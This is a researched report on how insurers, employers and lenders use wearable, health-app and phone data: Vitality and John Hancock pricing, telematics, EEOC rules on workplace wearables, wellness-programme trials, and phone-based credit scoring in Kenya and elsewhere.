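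Technical faults can also cost customers money. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5704802*, an ombudsman proposed £75 in compensation for a customer whose points had repeatedly gone unrecorded, noting that points affect the next year's premium. In OLG München (2022), a case about a disability policy linked to Vitality, the Munich appeal court found a clause unfair because it made the customer bear the whole risk of missing data, even when the insurer was at fault. In June 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck down two of the tariff's clauses as unclear and unfair to customers (*Streit um Fitness-Tarif*), but it did not ban fitness tariffs as such.

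British health insurers can base premiums on tracked activity and past claims, which the Affordable Care Act prevents in much of the US market. Vitality's *How we work out your health insurance renewal premium* says that members earn points for tracked activity and health checks, and that a higher status means a smaller increase at renewal. Status can matter most after an illness. In the example table in Vitality's *ABC Pricing*, a Bronze member who claims more than £1,200 in a year faces a 35% increase because of those claims. In a separate Vitality example, a Platinum member pays nothing extra for her claim. Someone too ill to exercise could therefore have both a large claim and a low status.

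### How a voluntary discount becomes pressure

A discount for sharing data can put pressure on people who would rather not share it, even when sharing is voluntary. Suppose an insurer covers four groups of equal size, whose members cost it an average of £200, £400, £600 and £800 a year. It can't tell the groups apart, so it charges everyone the overall average of £500. Then it offers anyone who shares their data a price equal to their own group's average cost.

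If sharing costs nothing, the £200 and £400 groups gain by accepting. The remaining people cost £700 on average, so the insurer raises their price to £700. The £600 group did not want to share when the price was £500, but can now save £100 by sharing. That leaves only the £800 group, whose members pay £800. They have kept their data private, but the insurer knows what they cost because everyone else has shared. Economists call this unravelling.

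Now suppose that sharing costs each person the equivalent of £150 in effort, equipment or lost privacy. At first only the £200 group shares, because its total cost is then £350 instead of £500. The other three groups average £600, so the pooled price rises to £600. The £400 group then shares too, because its total cost would be £550. This raises the pooled price for the remaining two groups to £700. Sharing would bring the £600 group's total cost to £750, so it stays in the pool and the process stops.

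| Group's yearly cost | Before the offer | Sharing is free | Sharing costs £150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200 | £500 | £200 | £350 |
| £400 | £500 | £400 | £550 |
| £600 | £500 | £600 | £700 |
| £800 | £500 | £800 | £700 |

The last column includes the cost of sharing. The £400 group shares because refusing would by then cost even more, but it still ends up £50 worse off than before the offer. Only the £200 group gains. The insurer collects the same total as before, while each person in the two groups that share bears an extra cost of £150.

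The example assumes that people know their own group, that the data reveal it accurately and that insurers set prices at cost. None of these assumptions holds exactly. Poor predictions would slow the process and lead insurers to charge some people too much or too little. Passive collection would speed it up, because someone who already wears a watch can share data with a few taps, and the main remaining drawback is the loss of privacy. The US Affordable Care Act stops the process for the policies it covers by forbidding insurers to offer the lower price.

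British customers face a version of this choice. The couple in the 2024 decision could have refused the optimiser, but they would have paid about £20 a month more from the start. The ombudsman found that removing it later would also raise their premium.

### Steps, deaths and who takes up the offer

Step counts can help insurers estimate a person's risk of death. The reinsurer Munich Re and the analytics firm Klarity studied data from UK Biobank, a research project that has followed more than 500,000 volunteers. Claims Journal's *Smartwatches Measuring Mortality Risks Are New Tool for Insurers* reports that people who walked at least 7,000 steps a day had a significantly lower risk of death, whatever their age, weight or smoking status. Smokers who reached that level had better prospects than non-smokers who walked fewer than 5,000 steps, and obese people who reached it had better prospects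 than less active people of normal weight.

These results make it plausible that step counts add information to what insurers already learn from their questions. They don't show that walking caused the whole difference, because people who are already ill often walk less. This hardly matters for pricing, which requires only a prediction, but it matters a great deal for the claim that paying people to walk will save lives. Munich Re and Klarity have a commercial interest in the result. The roughly 100,000 Biobank volunteers who wore a wrist sensor did so for only a week, with no money at stake. Step counts may predict risk less well when they earn a discount, because people can walk more on the days that count or give the watch to someone else.

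The largest study of whether rewards increase activity is *Incentives and physical activity* (Hafner, Pollard and van Stolk, 2018), which Discovery commissioned from RAND Europe, a research institute, to evaluate its own scheme. It covered 422,643 Vitality members in Britain, the United States and South Africa, all of whom could earn weekly rewards such as coffees and cinema tickets. About 91,000 had also taken an Apple Watch for a small initial payment, with monthly instalments that shrank to nothing if they exercised enough. In Britain, a member could avoid the £12.50 instalment by, for example, walking 12,500 steps on 20 days of the month. The study tested whether members try harder when they exercise to avoid a payment than when they exercise to win a treat.

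After taking the watch, members recorded 34% more active days, or 4.8 extra days a month. Hafner and colleagues compared each person's months before and after, which removes fixed differences between people. But the watches were not randomly assigned, and members may have ordered one just when they decided to get fit.

Part of the increase probably came from better recording. Among British members who had already logged heart-rate exercise, and so probably owned a tracker, the rise was about 11%, compared with 28% for all British members. Hafner and colleagues expected smaller gains in this group because its members were already more active. But in Britain they had 13.5 active days a month before the watch, barely more than the 13.2 for everyone who took one. Gyms verify visits without the watch, and among people who had used a gym before, visits rose by 8% to 10.5% across the three countries.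 The scheme probably did get people to exercise more, but by less than the headline figure.

*The Vitality Active Rewards with Apple Watch Benefit* (Romanelli, Parkinson and colleagues, 2023), a later RAND study of British members, found a 40% increase in active days with the first watch, 13% with the second and 11% with the third. Like the earlier study, it was observational and measured recorded activity, not illness or deaths.

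The largest percentage gains were among obese members who had been least active. John Hancock promoted the US figure, 200%, in a press release carried by InsuranceNewsNet's *John Hancock Touts Early Returns On Apple Watch Monitoring Plan* (2018). The release did not mention that, according to RAND, this amounted to 1.8 extra days a month. RAND also found that these members were much less likely to take the watch.

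Insurers argue that activity data could let them cover people they now refuse, such as a heavy applicant who walks every day. The Biobank comparison supports the principle, but Claims Journal notes that the same data could limit cover for others. John Hancock's scheme can't help people rejected at underwriting, because the company decides whom to insure before anyone earns points. To show that wearables widen access, an insurer would have to publish how many people it accepted because of the data after refusing them on the usual grounds. The evidence offered so far includes no such figures.

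It is easier to show that these schemes attract people who are already healthy. British members who took the watch had an average body-mass index of 25.9 beforehand, compared with 28.8 for those who did not, and they recorded about one more active day a month. The American pattern was less clear, because members who took the watch were slightly heavier than the others but almost four years younger. An insurer can profit from attracting customers who are cheaper to insure even if none of them becomes more active. But its rivals are left with the customers who cost more, so insurers as a whole save nothing.

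### Car insurance has already done this

Car insurers have tracked customers for years through devices in the car or a phone app, which they call telematics. It offers the best evidence of how voluntary tracking discounts work once they become common.

The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Telematics Survey Report* (2025) covers 18 insurers with about 81% of the state's car insurance market. Sixteen had a tracking programme, and the share of their policies enrolled rose from 9.5% in 2021 to 13.2% in 2023. The regulator tallied the 2023 renewal outcomes for the 263,703 enrolled policies whose price could change because of tracking.

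| Effect of tracking at renewal | Policies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rate | 82,170 | 31.2% |
| Higher rate | 62,233 | 23.6% |
| No change | about 119,300 | 45.2% |

The count covers only changes due to the tracking score, and the total premium may have moved the other way for other reasons. Some policies in the last row had not yet come up for renewal, and others may have kept a discount from an earlier year. The count also leaves out customers who left during the year. The regulator's statement that enrolment gives a customer about a 31% chance of a lower premium is therefore too precise. Still, a programme that many people join to save money raised the rates of nearly a quarter of these customers.

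The Consumer Federation of America (2025) lists Allstate, GEICO, Liberty Mutual, Progressive and Travelers as companies that raise premiums for poor driving scores. Five other large insurers, including State Farm, say they do not. Customers may also pay more if they leave the programme or supply too little data. In *Notice Requirements for Premium Increases*, the Maryland Insurance Administration tells insurers to state when a premium rose for either reason. The equivalent in life insurance would be a customer losing the discount because they stopped wearing the watch.

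Insurers can also make tracking a condition of cover. Maryland law forbids car insurers from requiring it, with some exceptions. In testimony on a bill to tighten the rules, Maryland Insurance Administration (2026) noted that some insurers connected to carmakers, and several smaller technology-based ones, still require tracking. The regulator took no position on banning this but warned that a ban might leave drivers with fewer products. It supported giving customers a way to contest inaccurate data.

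Many insurers in the survey keep driving data for five to 25 years, and a few keep it indefinitely. In 11 of the 16 programmes, another company collects the data. It includes location, phone movement and when the screen is on, so it also reveals a good deal about a driver's life outside the car. Even accurate data can be used unfairly. Dorothy Andrews of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners told Jackson that driving at night may signal risk, but that someone on a night shift may have no choice. Night shifts would also disturb the sleep and activity patterns recorded by a watch.

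In January 2025 Texas's attorney general sued Allstate and its data company, Arity, over data from drivers who may never have joined such a programme. According to the complaint, Arity paid developers to put its software in ordinary phone apps, including the family-tracking app Life360, and gathered location and movement data from more than 45 million Americans. The state alleges that Allstate used the data to set its own premiums and sold the data to other insurers, without proper notice or consent. Allstate says that Arity collects data with consent and complies with the law. The lawsuit doesn't prove these allegations, but the method is technically straightforward, since software kits inside apps can read a phone's sensors and share the data. Phone data can also make a passenger look like the driver, so a person could get a poor score for someone else's braking.

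If the allegations are true, refusing an insurer's tracking discount would not have kept a driver's data from insurers. Life insurers could try the same thing with movement data from phones, though no case shows that they have.

### State rules on outside data

US states regulate most insurance, and several now have rules for data that insurers get from outside the usual application. Colorado went furthest with a 2021 law, SB21-169. It requires insurers to test outside data, and the algorithms that use them, for unfair discrimination against protected groups, as Jackson describes. The protected characteristics include race, sex and disability. The state's regulation for life insurers took effect in 2023 and expressly covers biometric data and data from connected devices. It requires insurers to document the data and models they use and to make senior managers responsible for them. Colorado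 extended these governance rules to car and health insurers in 2025.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on artificial intelligence in December 2023, and many states have since issued their own versions. The bulletin states that existing laws against unfair discrimination apply to decisions made with AI. It also states that insurers should keep a written programme for managing these systems, including any data or models they buy, and show regulators the records on request. It doesn't ban any particular type of data. New York's insurance regulator issued more specific guidance in 2024, which says an insurer should tell an applicant which outside data led it to refuse cover or charge more. This would address one of the main problems with wearable data, that people can't correct data they don't know were used.

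These rules don't stop an insurer from charging inactive people more. Colorado treats a worse outcome for a protected group as unfair discrimination only if it exceeds what differences in the insurer's costs reasonably explain. A life insurer that based prices on step counts would probably charge many disabled people more, and it could defend the practice by showing that people who walk less die sooner.

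## How could employers use it?

An employer has more reasons than an insurer to want health data. It loses work when staff are ill, it may be liable if an exhausted driver crashes, and in the United States it often pays part of its workers' medical bills. But US law restricts employers more tightly than it restricts life insurers. An employer generally can't make staff wear a health sensor just because the data would help it predict costs. Most documented uses involve safety devices and wellness programmes. There appears to be no documented case of an employer rejecting or dismissing someone because of an illness or pregnancy inferred from wearable data, but such cases would be hard to find.

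### What reaches the employer

Job applicants have the strongest legal protection. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the main US law against disability discrimination, an employer may not ask about disabilities or require a medical examination before making a job offer. After a conditional offer, it may require an examination only if everyone entering the same kind of job must take one. No employer is known to ask applicants for their watch data. Using a score from a data broker would be harder to detect than asking for the data, because the employer would receive only a number and the applicant would see nothing. Advisory Board (2019), summarising a Washington Post article, described a fear that companies would combine workers' health data with outside information such as credit scores to make "individual risk forecasts", though in hiring this is still only a fear.

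Some employers require existing staff to wear devices. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, collected views on this in *Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2024). Commenters described wearables that track workers' movement, conversations, heart rate and blood pressure in warehouses, heavy industry, healthcare and offices. Depending on the product, the employer may get a live feed for each worker, a daily score, or only an alert when a reading crosses a limit.

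For a follow-up report, *Digital Surveillance*, GAO reviewed 122 studies and interviewed 11 organisations. Seven of the organisations said employers could use monitoring tools for purposes they were not designed for, such as judging productivity with a safety device. Eight warned of decisions made without human review. The possible consequences include lower pay, fewer hours and dismissal. These are mostly accounts of what could happen, and they cover cameras and computer monitoring as well as wearables. The federal agencies that investigate workers' complaints told GAO they don't track which ones involve digital surveillance, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none.

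In a wellness programme, staff share data in return for a reward. In KFF's *2023 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2023), 10% of US firms that offered health benefits and had at least 50 workers collected data from apps or wearables for a wellness programme, about the same as in 2019. An outside company often runs the programme. A federal rule generally lets the employer see the medical information only in aggregate, such as the share of staff with high blood pressure, unless it needs more to run the health plan. But Oura's platform for organisations can show an employer the name and nightly sleep of a worker who consents. The employer may also learn who joined, because it often pays the reward. There is little evidence that managers use any of this information to make decisions about individuals.

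### When a watch counts as a medical examination

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces US laws against job discrimination. In December 2024 it published a fact sheet, *Wearables in the Workplace*, on how those laws apply to wearables.

Under the ADA, a medical examination is any procedure or test that seeks information about a person's health or physical or mental impairments. Using a device that measures blood pressure, tracks eye movements or records brain activity may therefore count as one. Questions an employee must answer to use the device, such as which prescription drugs they take, may be "disability-related inquiries", which the ADA restricts in the same way as medical examinations. These limits protect all employees, disabled or not.

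An employer may require an examination if it is "job related and consistent with business necessity". *Wearable Technology in the Workplace* (Benson, Haubert and Mickley, 2026) explains that the employer needs a reasonable belief, based on objective evidence, that a medical condition will impair an employee's ability to do the essential parts of the job or make that employee a direct threat to safety. Knowing or suspecting that someone is ill is not enough. If a forklift driver had blacked out twice at work, the employer could probably require a medical test, but it would struggle to justify heart monitors for all 40 of its drivers because one of them might have an undiagnosed condition. The EEOC thought this kind of individual safety assessment might have limited relevance to wearables.

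The ADA also allows examinations that a federal safety law requires, and some examinations of police officers, firefighters and others whose work affects public safety. For consumer wearables, the most important exception is for voluntary employee health programmes that are reasonably designed to promote health or prevent disease. In the EEOC's example, an employer can't use this exception because it gives a worker no choice about wearing a company watch that records his vital signs and gait.

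Even when an employer is allowed to collect medical data, it must keep the data in separate medical files and treat them as confidential, with limited exceptions. A supervisor should not be able to view a worker's heart-rate history alongside their attendance record.

The EEOC also gave examples of decisions that could be illegal even if the employer had collected the data lawfully:

- An employer infers from heart rate, fatigue or temperature that a woman is pregnant, and fires her or puts her on unpaid leave against her will.
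- An employer infers or predicts menopause from heart-rate variability and skin temperature, and refuses a promotion.
- An employer fires someone for a raised heart rate that results from a heart condition.
- An employer penalises workers with dark skin on the basis of a sensor that is less accurate for them.

These examples are hypothetical, but Apple's research showed that inferring pregnancy is technically realistic. An employer who acted on such an inference would also harm women the model wrongly flagged as pregnant.

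The law is less clear about ordinary movement data. A model can estimate health from a step count or location log, though neither is obviously medical. Whether collecting this data counts as a medical examination may depend on whether the employer was seeking health information. Even if collecting it is legal, using it can be illegal. Benson and colleagues describe a location tracker that flags an employee's long toilet breaks. If a digestive condition causes the breaks, disciplining the employee could violate the ADA. Benson and colleagues found little or no case law on wearables in employment, so courts have yet to settle these questions.

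### What changed after the withdrawal

The EEOC withdrew the fact sheet in January 2025, after the president and the agency's leadership changed. Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten*, a law-firm alert, lists it among several documents on AI and monitoring that the EEOC and the Department of Labor removed from their websites. The fact sheet had only explained existing laws, which did not change, so an employer that fires a woman because it infers she is pregnant can still be breaking the law. In April 2026 Benson and colleagues, who work for the office that oversees employment law in Congress, gave much the same account of the ADA as the fact sheet had.

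Enforcement has changed more. A 2025 executive order directed agencies to stop pursuing cases of disparate impact, in which an employer's policy applies to everyone alike but hurts one group more without sufficient business reason. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC told its offices to close investigations of such complaints by 30 September 2025. A former Amazon driver has sued the agency for dropping her complaint, which alleged that delivery quotas affected women more by effectively denying drivers toilet breaks.

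This policy does not affect the ADA's limits on medical examinations or cases of intentional discrimination, such as firing someone over an inferred pregnancy. But when a sensor is less accurate on dark skin, an employer that gives everyone the same device may not intend any harm, so the affected workers' best claim would often be disparate impact. They can still sue, but they would have to gather the evidence without the agency's help.

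### State laws on monitoring at work

Several states regulate workplace monitoring, mostly by requiring employers to tell staff about it. The table shows three laws from 2026.

| State | Start | Main rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | 29 July 2026 | Employers must give notice before monitoring starts and once a year; staff may refuse monitoring apps on their own devices | $100 to $500 per violation |
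| Connecticut | 1 October 2026 | Employers must state the types of monitoring and where it may occur, and post notices there | Up to $500 for a first offence, rising to $3,000 |
| California | Signed into law by 30 September 2026 | Employers may not use AI tools to infer emotions or collect neural data | Up to $500 per violation |

The Maine Legislature summarises the state's rules on employer surveillance, and Bernstein Shur's *Maine Enacts Law to Protect Workers from Employer Surveillance* gives the start date and penalties. The right to refuse an app covers only personal devices, so it would not help an employee with an employer-issued watch. Employees also can't sue under the law themselves, according to JD Supra's *Maine Sets New Restrictions on Workplace Monitoring and Surveillance*.

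Connecticut has expanded its 1998 electronic monitoring law, but it covers only information that employers collect on their own premises, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *Deadline Imminent for Connecticut's Expanded Electronic Monitoring Law* (2026). A ring that records an employee's sleep at home therefore seems to fall outside it. An employer with reasonable grounds to monitor for security and employee safety does not have to name the locations it monitors (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2026).

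California came closest to regulating inferences about health. Legislators first proposed to stop employers using surveillance tools to infer disability, among other characteristics, but later removed this, as successive drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) show. The final law covers emotional states and neural data (measurements of nervous system activity) and does not prohibit tools used to ensure safety. An employer that used AI to infer a worker's mood from a watch could break this law, but using the same watch to infer pregnancy would fall only under other laws, such as those on discrimination. The European Union also bans emotion recognition at work, with exceptions for medical and safety uses.

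An Illinois law, effective in 2026, could fill part of the gap left by the EEOC. According to Cooley, it prohibits employers from using AI in ways that result in discrimination. It could apply to an AI system that uses data from sensors that work badly on dark skin to score workers, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate.

### What happened when researchers tested a wellness programme

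Many employers expect wellness programmes to make staff healthier and so reduce medical costs. Jones, Molitor and Reif tested this in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, a study at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. In 2016 they invited 12,459 employees to join, and 4,834 enrolled by completing a survey. They randomly assigned 3,300 of these people to a group that could join a two-year programme and 1,534 to a control group that could not.

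The programme consisted of health screenings, online questionnaires about habits, and activities such as exercise and weight-management classes. Employees could take part during paid time and earn between $50 and $650 over the two years, with the amount also set at random. The programme wasn't built around wearables, so the study only provides evidence about rewards for taking part in wellness programmes.

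After a year, the researchers found no significant effect on 40 of 42 outcomes, including medical spending, sick leave, gym visits and self-reported health. Employees offered the programme were more likely to say they had ever had a health screening and that management made health and safety a priority. Only the effect on screening lasted. After 30 months, the programme still had no detectable effect on medical spending, sick leave, promotions or how many people left their jobs.

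Jones and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals ruled out 84% of 112 earlier published estimates of effects on medical spending and absence. Many earlier studies had simply compared participants with non-participants, which could explain the difference. When Jones and colleagues made the same comparison, participants spent $137 a month less on medical care, but the randomised comparison showed no such saving.

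Of the employees offered the programme, 56% completed the first screening and questionnaire. In the 13 months before the programme, their medical spending was already $115 a month lower on average than that of the others, or about a quarter of average spending. They were also more likely to have entered a local running event and less likely to be in the lowest-paid quarter of staff.

Participants had taken slightly more sick leave beforehand and were less likely to work more than 50 hours a week, so they were not simply model employees. People with no medical spending and people with very high spending were both less likely to join. Participants still had lower medical spending on average, because a few very expensive patients account for so much of the total.

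### Sorting workers without changing their health

A programme that attracts workers who cost less to insure can shift costs onto their colleagues even if it makes no one healthier. Suppose an employer raises everyone's yearly insurance contribution by $300 and gives $600 back to anyone who completes a screening. If half the staff do, the employer collects the same total as before, but participants are $300 better off and everyone else is $300 worse off. If non-participants are sicker and more often low-paid, as in Illinois, the reward moves money from them to healthier colleagues. Outside funders paid for the Illinois rewards, so employees there avoided this transfer.

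The programme could also change who works for the employer. Healthy people may see the reward as extra pay for what they already do, and so be more likely to take the job or stay in it. Jones and colleagues estimated how much of this would be needed to cover the programme's cost:

- The programme cost $271 per participant, and about 22% of eligible employees took part, so it cost about $59 per eligible employee.
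- Participants' medical bills were $1,658 a year lower than non-participants'. After the $271 cost, replacing a typical non-participant with a typical participant would save $1,387.
- Dividing $59 by $1,387 gives about 4.3%. The programme would pay for itself if the share of staff who resembled participants rose by 4.3 percentage points.

A wellness programme could give an employer a healthier workforce without any manager seeing a health record, if healthier people were more likely to join or stay. The Illinois study did not find this effect on retention, and its 30-month results ruled out an increase of more than 2.4 percentage points. The study could not test whether such a programme attracts healthier applicants, so that remains possible but unproven.

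Rewards for wearable data could favour healthier, better-paid staff more than rewards for a one-off screening do, because people who own wearables are already healthier and better paid on average, and some people who can easily attend a screening can't meet a daily step target. The insurance studies of Apple Watch rewards suggest that such a programme could also help some workers.

### The safety case

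Employers have a stronger argument for wearables in dangerous jobs, where a sensor may detect a problem before the worker does. A device that measures heart rate and body temperature could alert a worker to rest before they collapse from heat. Ten of the 11 organisations in GAO's follow-up said monitoring tools can warn workers about health and safety problems. Of the studies GAO reviewed, 13 found that monitoring can reduce the risk of injury and four found that it increased the risk.

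Some employers already use fatigue monitors. *Your Brain Clocks In* (Gelman, 2026) cites the legal scholar Nita Farahany's account of SmartCap, an Australian firm that puts sensors in hard hats and caps to record brain activity. Farahany reported in 2023 that more than 5,000 companies, in industries such as mining, trucking and rail, were using this kind of tracking to check that workers were awake. That figure shows that employers want such devices, but it doesn't measure whether the devices prevent crashes.

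A May 2026 review of 60 studies found that wearables can help detect hazards, but found little evidence of a sustained reduction in accidents (Nordqvist, *Workplace wearables*, 2026). Newer sensors may not yet be accurate enough to rely on. In a test described in Occupational Health & Safety's *Researchers Test Wearable Sweat Sensor at Construction Site* (2026), a sweat sensor sent data for nearly three hours of a normal workday, but its developers still had to establish that the readings were accurate.

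*How Data-Rich Workplaces Can Improve Worker Safety, Health, and Experience* (2025), by the US technology think tank ITIF, argues that GAO's earlier report obscured the benefits of workplace monitoring with "alarmist framing". GAO's follow-up covers the benefits more fully, but also suggests that the outcome depends on how the employer uses the data. Seven of the organisations said that productivity monitoring can push people to work faster and so increase injuries. For example, a manager could use movement data from a heart-rate band to demand that a warehouse worker speed up, even as the band warns the worker to slow down.

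Safety also justifies less data sharing than an employer might want. A device can warn a worker about heat by vibrating on their wrist. A supervisor may need to know that someone has collapsed or must move into the shade, but does not need that person's heart rate from last month. Stored readings can also be used in other disputes. Gelman expects fatigue data to affect claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work, although he writes that no one in the field has yet thought to subpoena it. The data could show that an employer ignored a driver's exhaustion, or that the driver ignored a warning.

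A safety purpose doesn't exempt a device from the ADA. An employer that makes everyone on a hot building site wear a heart-rate band may be requiring a medical examination. Unless a federal safety rule requires the monitoring, the employer would have to show business necessity or make the band part of a genuinely voluntary health programme.

### Can an employee freely agree?

An employee who refuses a device may worry about their pay, their shifts or what their manager will think. Whether their agreement is voluntary therefore depends largely on the consequences of refusing. US law is unclear on how large a financial incentive can be before agreement stops being voluntary. In 2016 the EEOC capped rewards for sharing medical information at 30% of the cost of an individual employee's health cover. A court struck down this limit in 2017, and the EEOC then withdrew it. Groom Law Group, a law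 firm that advises on employee benefits, says no guidance has replaced it.

Jones and colleagues calculated from the 2017 cost of family cover that health insurance rules would let many employers offer rewards or impose penalties of more than $5,000 a year. But only 13% of large firms offered more than $500, and 4% offered more than $1,000.

Groom Law Group reports that health plans increasingly require members who want GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, to join a wellness programme. Members may have to wear a fitness tracker and a continuous glucose monitor. Someone who can't afford the drug without insurance has little choice about sharing the data these devices collect.

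When less is at stake, many people do refuse. In Illinois, 44% of those offered the programme did not complete the first screening and questionnaire, despite paid time off and rewards of up to $200 for that step. Not all of them stayed away because of privacy. Occupational Health & Safety's *Why Workers Skip Wellness Programs* (2026) lists long shifts, cost, language barriers and privacy concerns among the reasons.

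Refusing to take part can itself hint at a worker's medical costs. Non-participants in Illinois had higher costs on average, so a list of who declined would have weakly predicted cost, even without any health data. Workers can choose more freely if an outside organisation runs the programme and does not tell the employer who joined. Participation can't be kept private when the device is a hard hat or a wristband that a supervisor can see.

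Unions can object to a device without singling out any worker. Benson and colleagues explain that employers in the legislative branch must notify a union and give it a chance to bargain before requiring staff to wear new devices. But the employer can decline to bargain over the technology itself, so the union can negotiate only over its effects. In *Wearable tracking and biometric monitoring*, the Canadian union CUPE argues that workers have a right to know what data employers collect, how they use them and who can see them. Knowing this would help workers challenge misuse, but it would not make it easier for them to refuse a device.

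Legal limits on collecting health data protect people who would be afraid to refuse their employer. Argento, Kelley and O'Brien write in *EEOC Fact Sheet on Wearable Technologies Indicates Growing Concern over Employee Monitoring* that intrusive and continuous surveillance of employees typically breaks data protection law in the European Union. The ADA similarly forbids employers to require unjustified medical examinations. It protects people least in voluntary programmes, where employers can offer a reward for the same data and no federal rule limits the size of the reward.

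## Could lenders score people by how they behave with their phones?

Lenders already do this, mostly in countries where few people have a credit history. Loan apps in Kenya and elsewhere have used call logs, text messages and contact lists to decide who gets a loan. There appears to be no documented case of a lender using health data from a watch, ring or health app. But illness can lower a person's score even without health data, because behaviour such as staying up late can be a sign of both illness and credit risk.

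### How a lender builds a score

A credit score estimates how likely someone is to repay. Lenders and credit bureaus build one by finding the features that best separate past borrowers who repaid from those who did not. These features are usually financial. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018) describes a German bureau score that draws on debts, past payments to banks, shops and utilities, and sociodemographic data. Among the shoppers in the study, about 1% of those with a score of 98 out of 100 defaulted within roughly four months, compared with 5% of those with a score of 90.

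Someone who has never borrowed may have no credit score. An old estimate from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, puts the number of such people in the United States at 45 million. The regulator suggests lenders could consider rent, phone bills or bank deposits instead. In Kenya, credit bureaus cover only about 40% of small businesses, according to a draft World Bank report cited in *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026).

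A new lender also has no past borrowers to learn from, so it starts by guessing who will repay. One Kenyan start-up assumed that people with a lot of money passing through their accounts would repay small loans. Only about 20% did, perhaps because the late fees were too small to bother them.

### Phone records and late-night orders

*Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2017) reports one of the first large tests of using phone data to predict repayment. The study covered 7,068 customers of a South American phone company who switched from prepaid service to a monthly bill, which gave each about $30 of credit a month. Eleven per cent defaulted, meaning they paid more than 15 days late.

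The researchers had records of each customer's calls and texts before the switch, typically for 16 weeks. These showed the time, the other party, the length of calls and the phone mast used, but not the content. The researchers calculated about 5,500 features from these records, such as how regularly a person used the phone and how far they travelled. In their most cautious model, the riskiest fifth of customers were 2.8 times as likely to default as the safest fifth. If the company had ranked customers with credit records by risk and accepted only the safer half, 9.7% of those accepted would have defaulted if it had used the bureau's data, and 8.3% if it had used phone records.

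The best phone model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.60 when the researchers trained it on earlier customers and tested it on later ones. The best bureau model scored 0.55 on the same test. The study measured unpaid phone bills, so the results may not hold for other loans. Grissen had worked for a credit-scoring firm that helped arrange the study. The phone company later adopted a similar system.

Berg and colleagues used much simpler data. They examined 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop that sent goods before customers paid. The shop recorded ten facts about each visit, including the device, the email provider and the time of day. The table shows default rates among customers who had a credit bureau score.

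| Customers | Share who defaulted |
|---|---|
| All | 0.94% |
| Ordered from a desktop computer | 0.74% |
| Ordered from a mobile phone | 2.14% |
| Used an Apple mobile system | 1.07% |
| Used Android | 1.79% |
| Ordered between midnight and 6 a.m. | 1.97% |
| Mistyped their email address | 5.09% |

A model using only these facts had an AUC of 0.696, slightly above the credit bureau score's 0.683. A model combining the two reached 0.736. But about 98% of the night-time customers paid, so a shop that refused them all would lose about 50 good customers for every default it avoided.

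Recent models use far more data. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) describes a model that predicts default by learning from customers' transactions, much as SensorFM learned from watch readings. The developers have deployed the model to more than 100 million users. The paper reports that it improved AUC by 1.25%, three times the gain of a typical new model that makes a significant difference to the business. The model doesn't use phone sensors, but if such small gains are valuable, a lender could have a reason to add sensor data even if they predict repayment only weakly.

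### What loan apps took from phones

In 2012 a Kenyan bank and the phone company Safaricom launched M-Shwari, which offered small loans based on customers' call records and airtime purchases. Lenders without access to Safaricom's records then built apps that collected data from the phone itself. Fortune (2015) reported that one of these lenders, Branch, used text messages, call logs and contact lists.

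Mwesigwa and colleagues spent nine months in 2025 with people who build credit scores in Nairobi. Many regarded text messages as the best source of data. Kenyans receive a text after every mobile payment, so an app that can read their texts can reconstruct much of their spending, including on health. The head of one start-up said its customer profiles showed where people ate and whether they gambled, and that the data could be useful "down to even healthcare". This is the closest the study comes to documenting health information in lending. It does not show that any lender refused someone a loan because of their health spending.

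Some lenders have also used phone data to collect debts. *The Cost of Convenience* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) describes apps that threatened borrowers and told their contacts that the borrowers were criminals. News reports have linked such harassment to suicides in India, Pakistan and the Philippines. Several governments responded by banning loan apps from accessing certain data, even if the borrower agrees.

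| Country | Data that loan apps may not access |
|---|---|
| India | Files and media, contacts, call logs, phone functions, biometrics |
| Kenya | Contacts, for debt collection |
| Nigeria | Files and media, contacts, call logs |
| Pakistan | Contacts, photos, text messages |
| Philippines | Contacts, email, social media |

Indonesia and Thailand rely on the user's consent instead. Google bars loan apps in its Play Store from contacts, photos, precise location and some other data, but Akanji and colleagues found that its list of data barred to lenders leaves out call logs and text messages. A call log shows whom a borrower talks to most, so it can replace a contact list.

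Akanji and colleagues checked about 435 loan apps from five countries. Of the 342 that regulators had approved, 141 requested data that national rules prohibited and 147 broke Google's rules. A request does not prove that an app used the data, but in further tests 37 apps sent sensitive data as soon as they were opened, before the user had registered. Google removed 93 apps after the researchers reported them.

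These bans mostly protect borrowers and their contacts from harassment, and do much less to limit what a lender can infer from the data it may still collect. Credolab's guide *Google Play Personal Loans Policy* says that lenders can preserve their models' accuracy despite Google's restrictions. The claim is plausible because many phone signals overlap, but Credolab sells phone-based scores and so has an interest in making it.

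### Has a lender used data collected for health?

*Digital phenotyping and sensitive health data* (Perez-Pozuelo, Spathis and colleagues, 2021) lists unfair credit scoring among the possible misuses of digital phenotyping but does not describe a case. Two companies have come close to this kind of scoring.

J.Score, a Japanese lender owned by Mizuho Bank and SoftBank, scored people out of 1,000 and offered better loan terms to those with higher scores. J.Score's company presentation *情報銀行認定事業者としての取組について* (2020) says people could raise their scores by using a "Habit Change" feature in its app. It is unclear whether the habits included sleep or exercise. Scores also rose as customers supplied more information, so anyone who kept their habits private gave up a possible advantage, as with insurance discounts. Free Malaysia Today's *Mizuho, SoftBank to close money-losing AI credit score service*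 (2022) reports that J.Score's owners decided to close it in 2022 because it had too few users.

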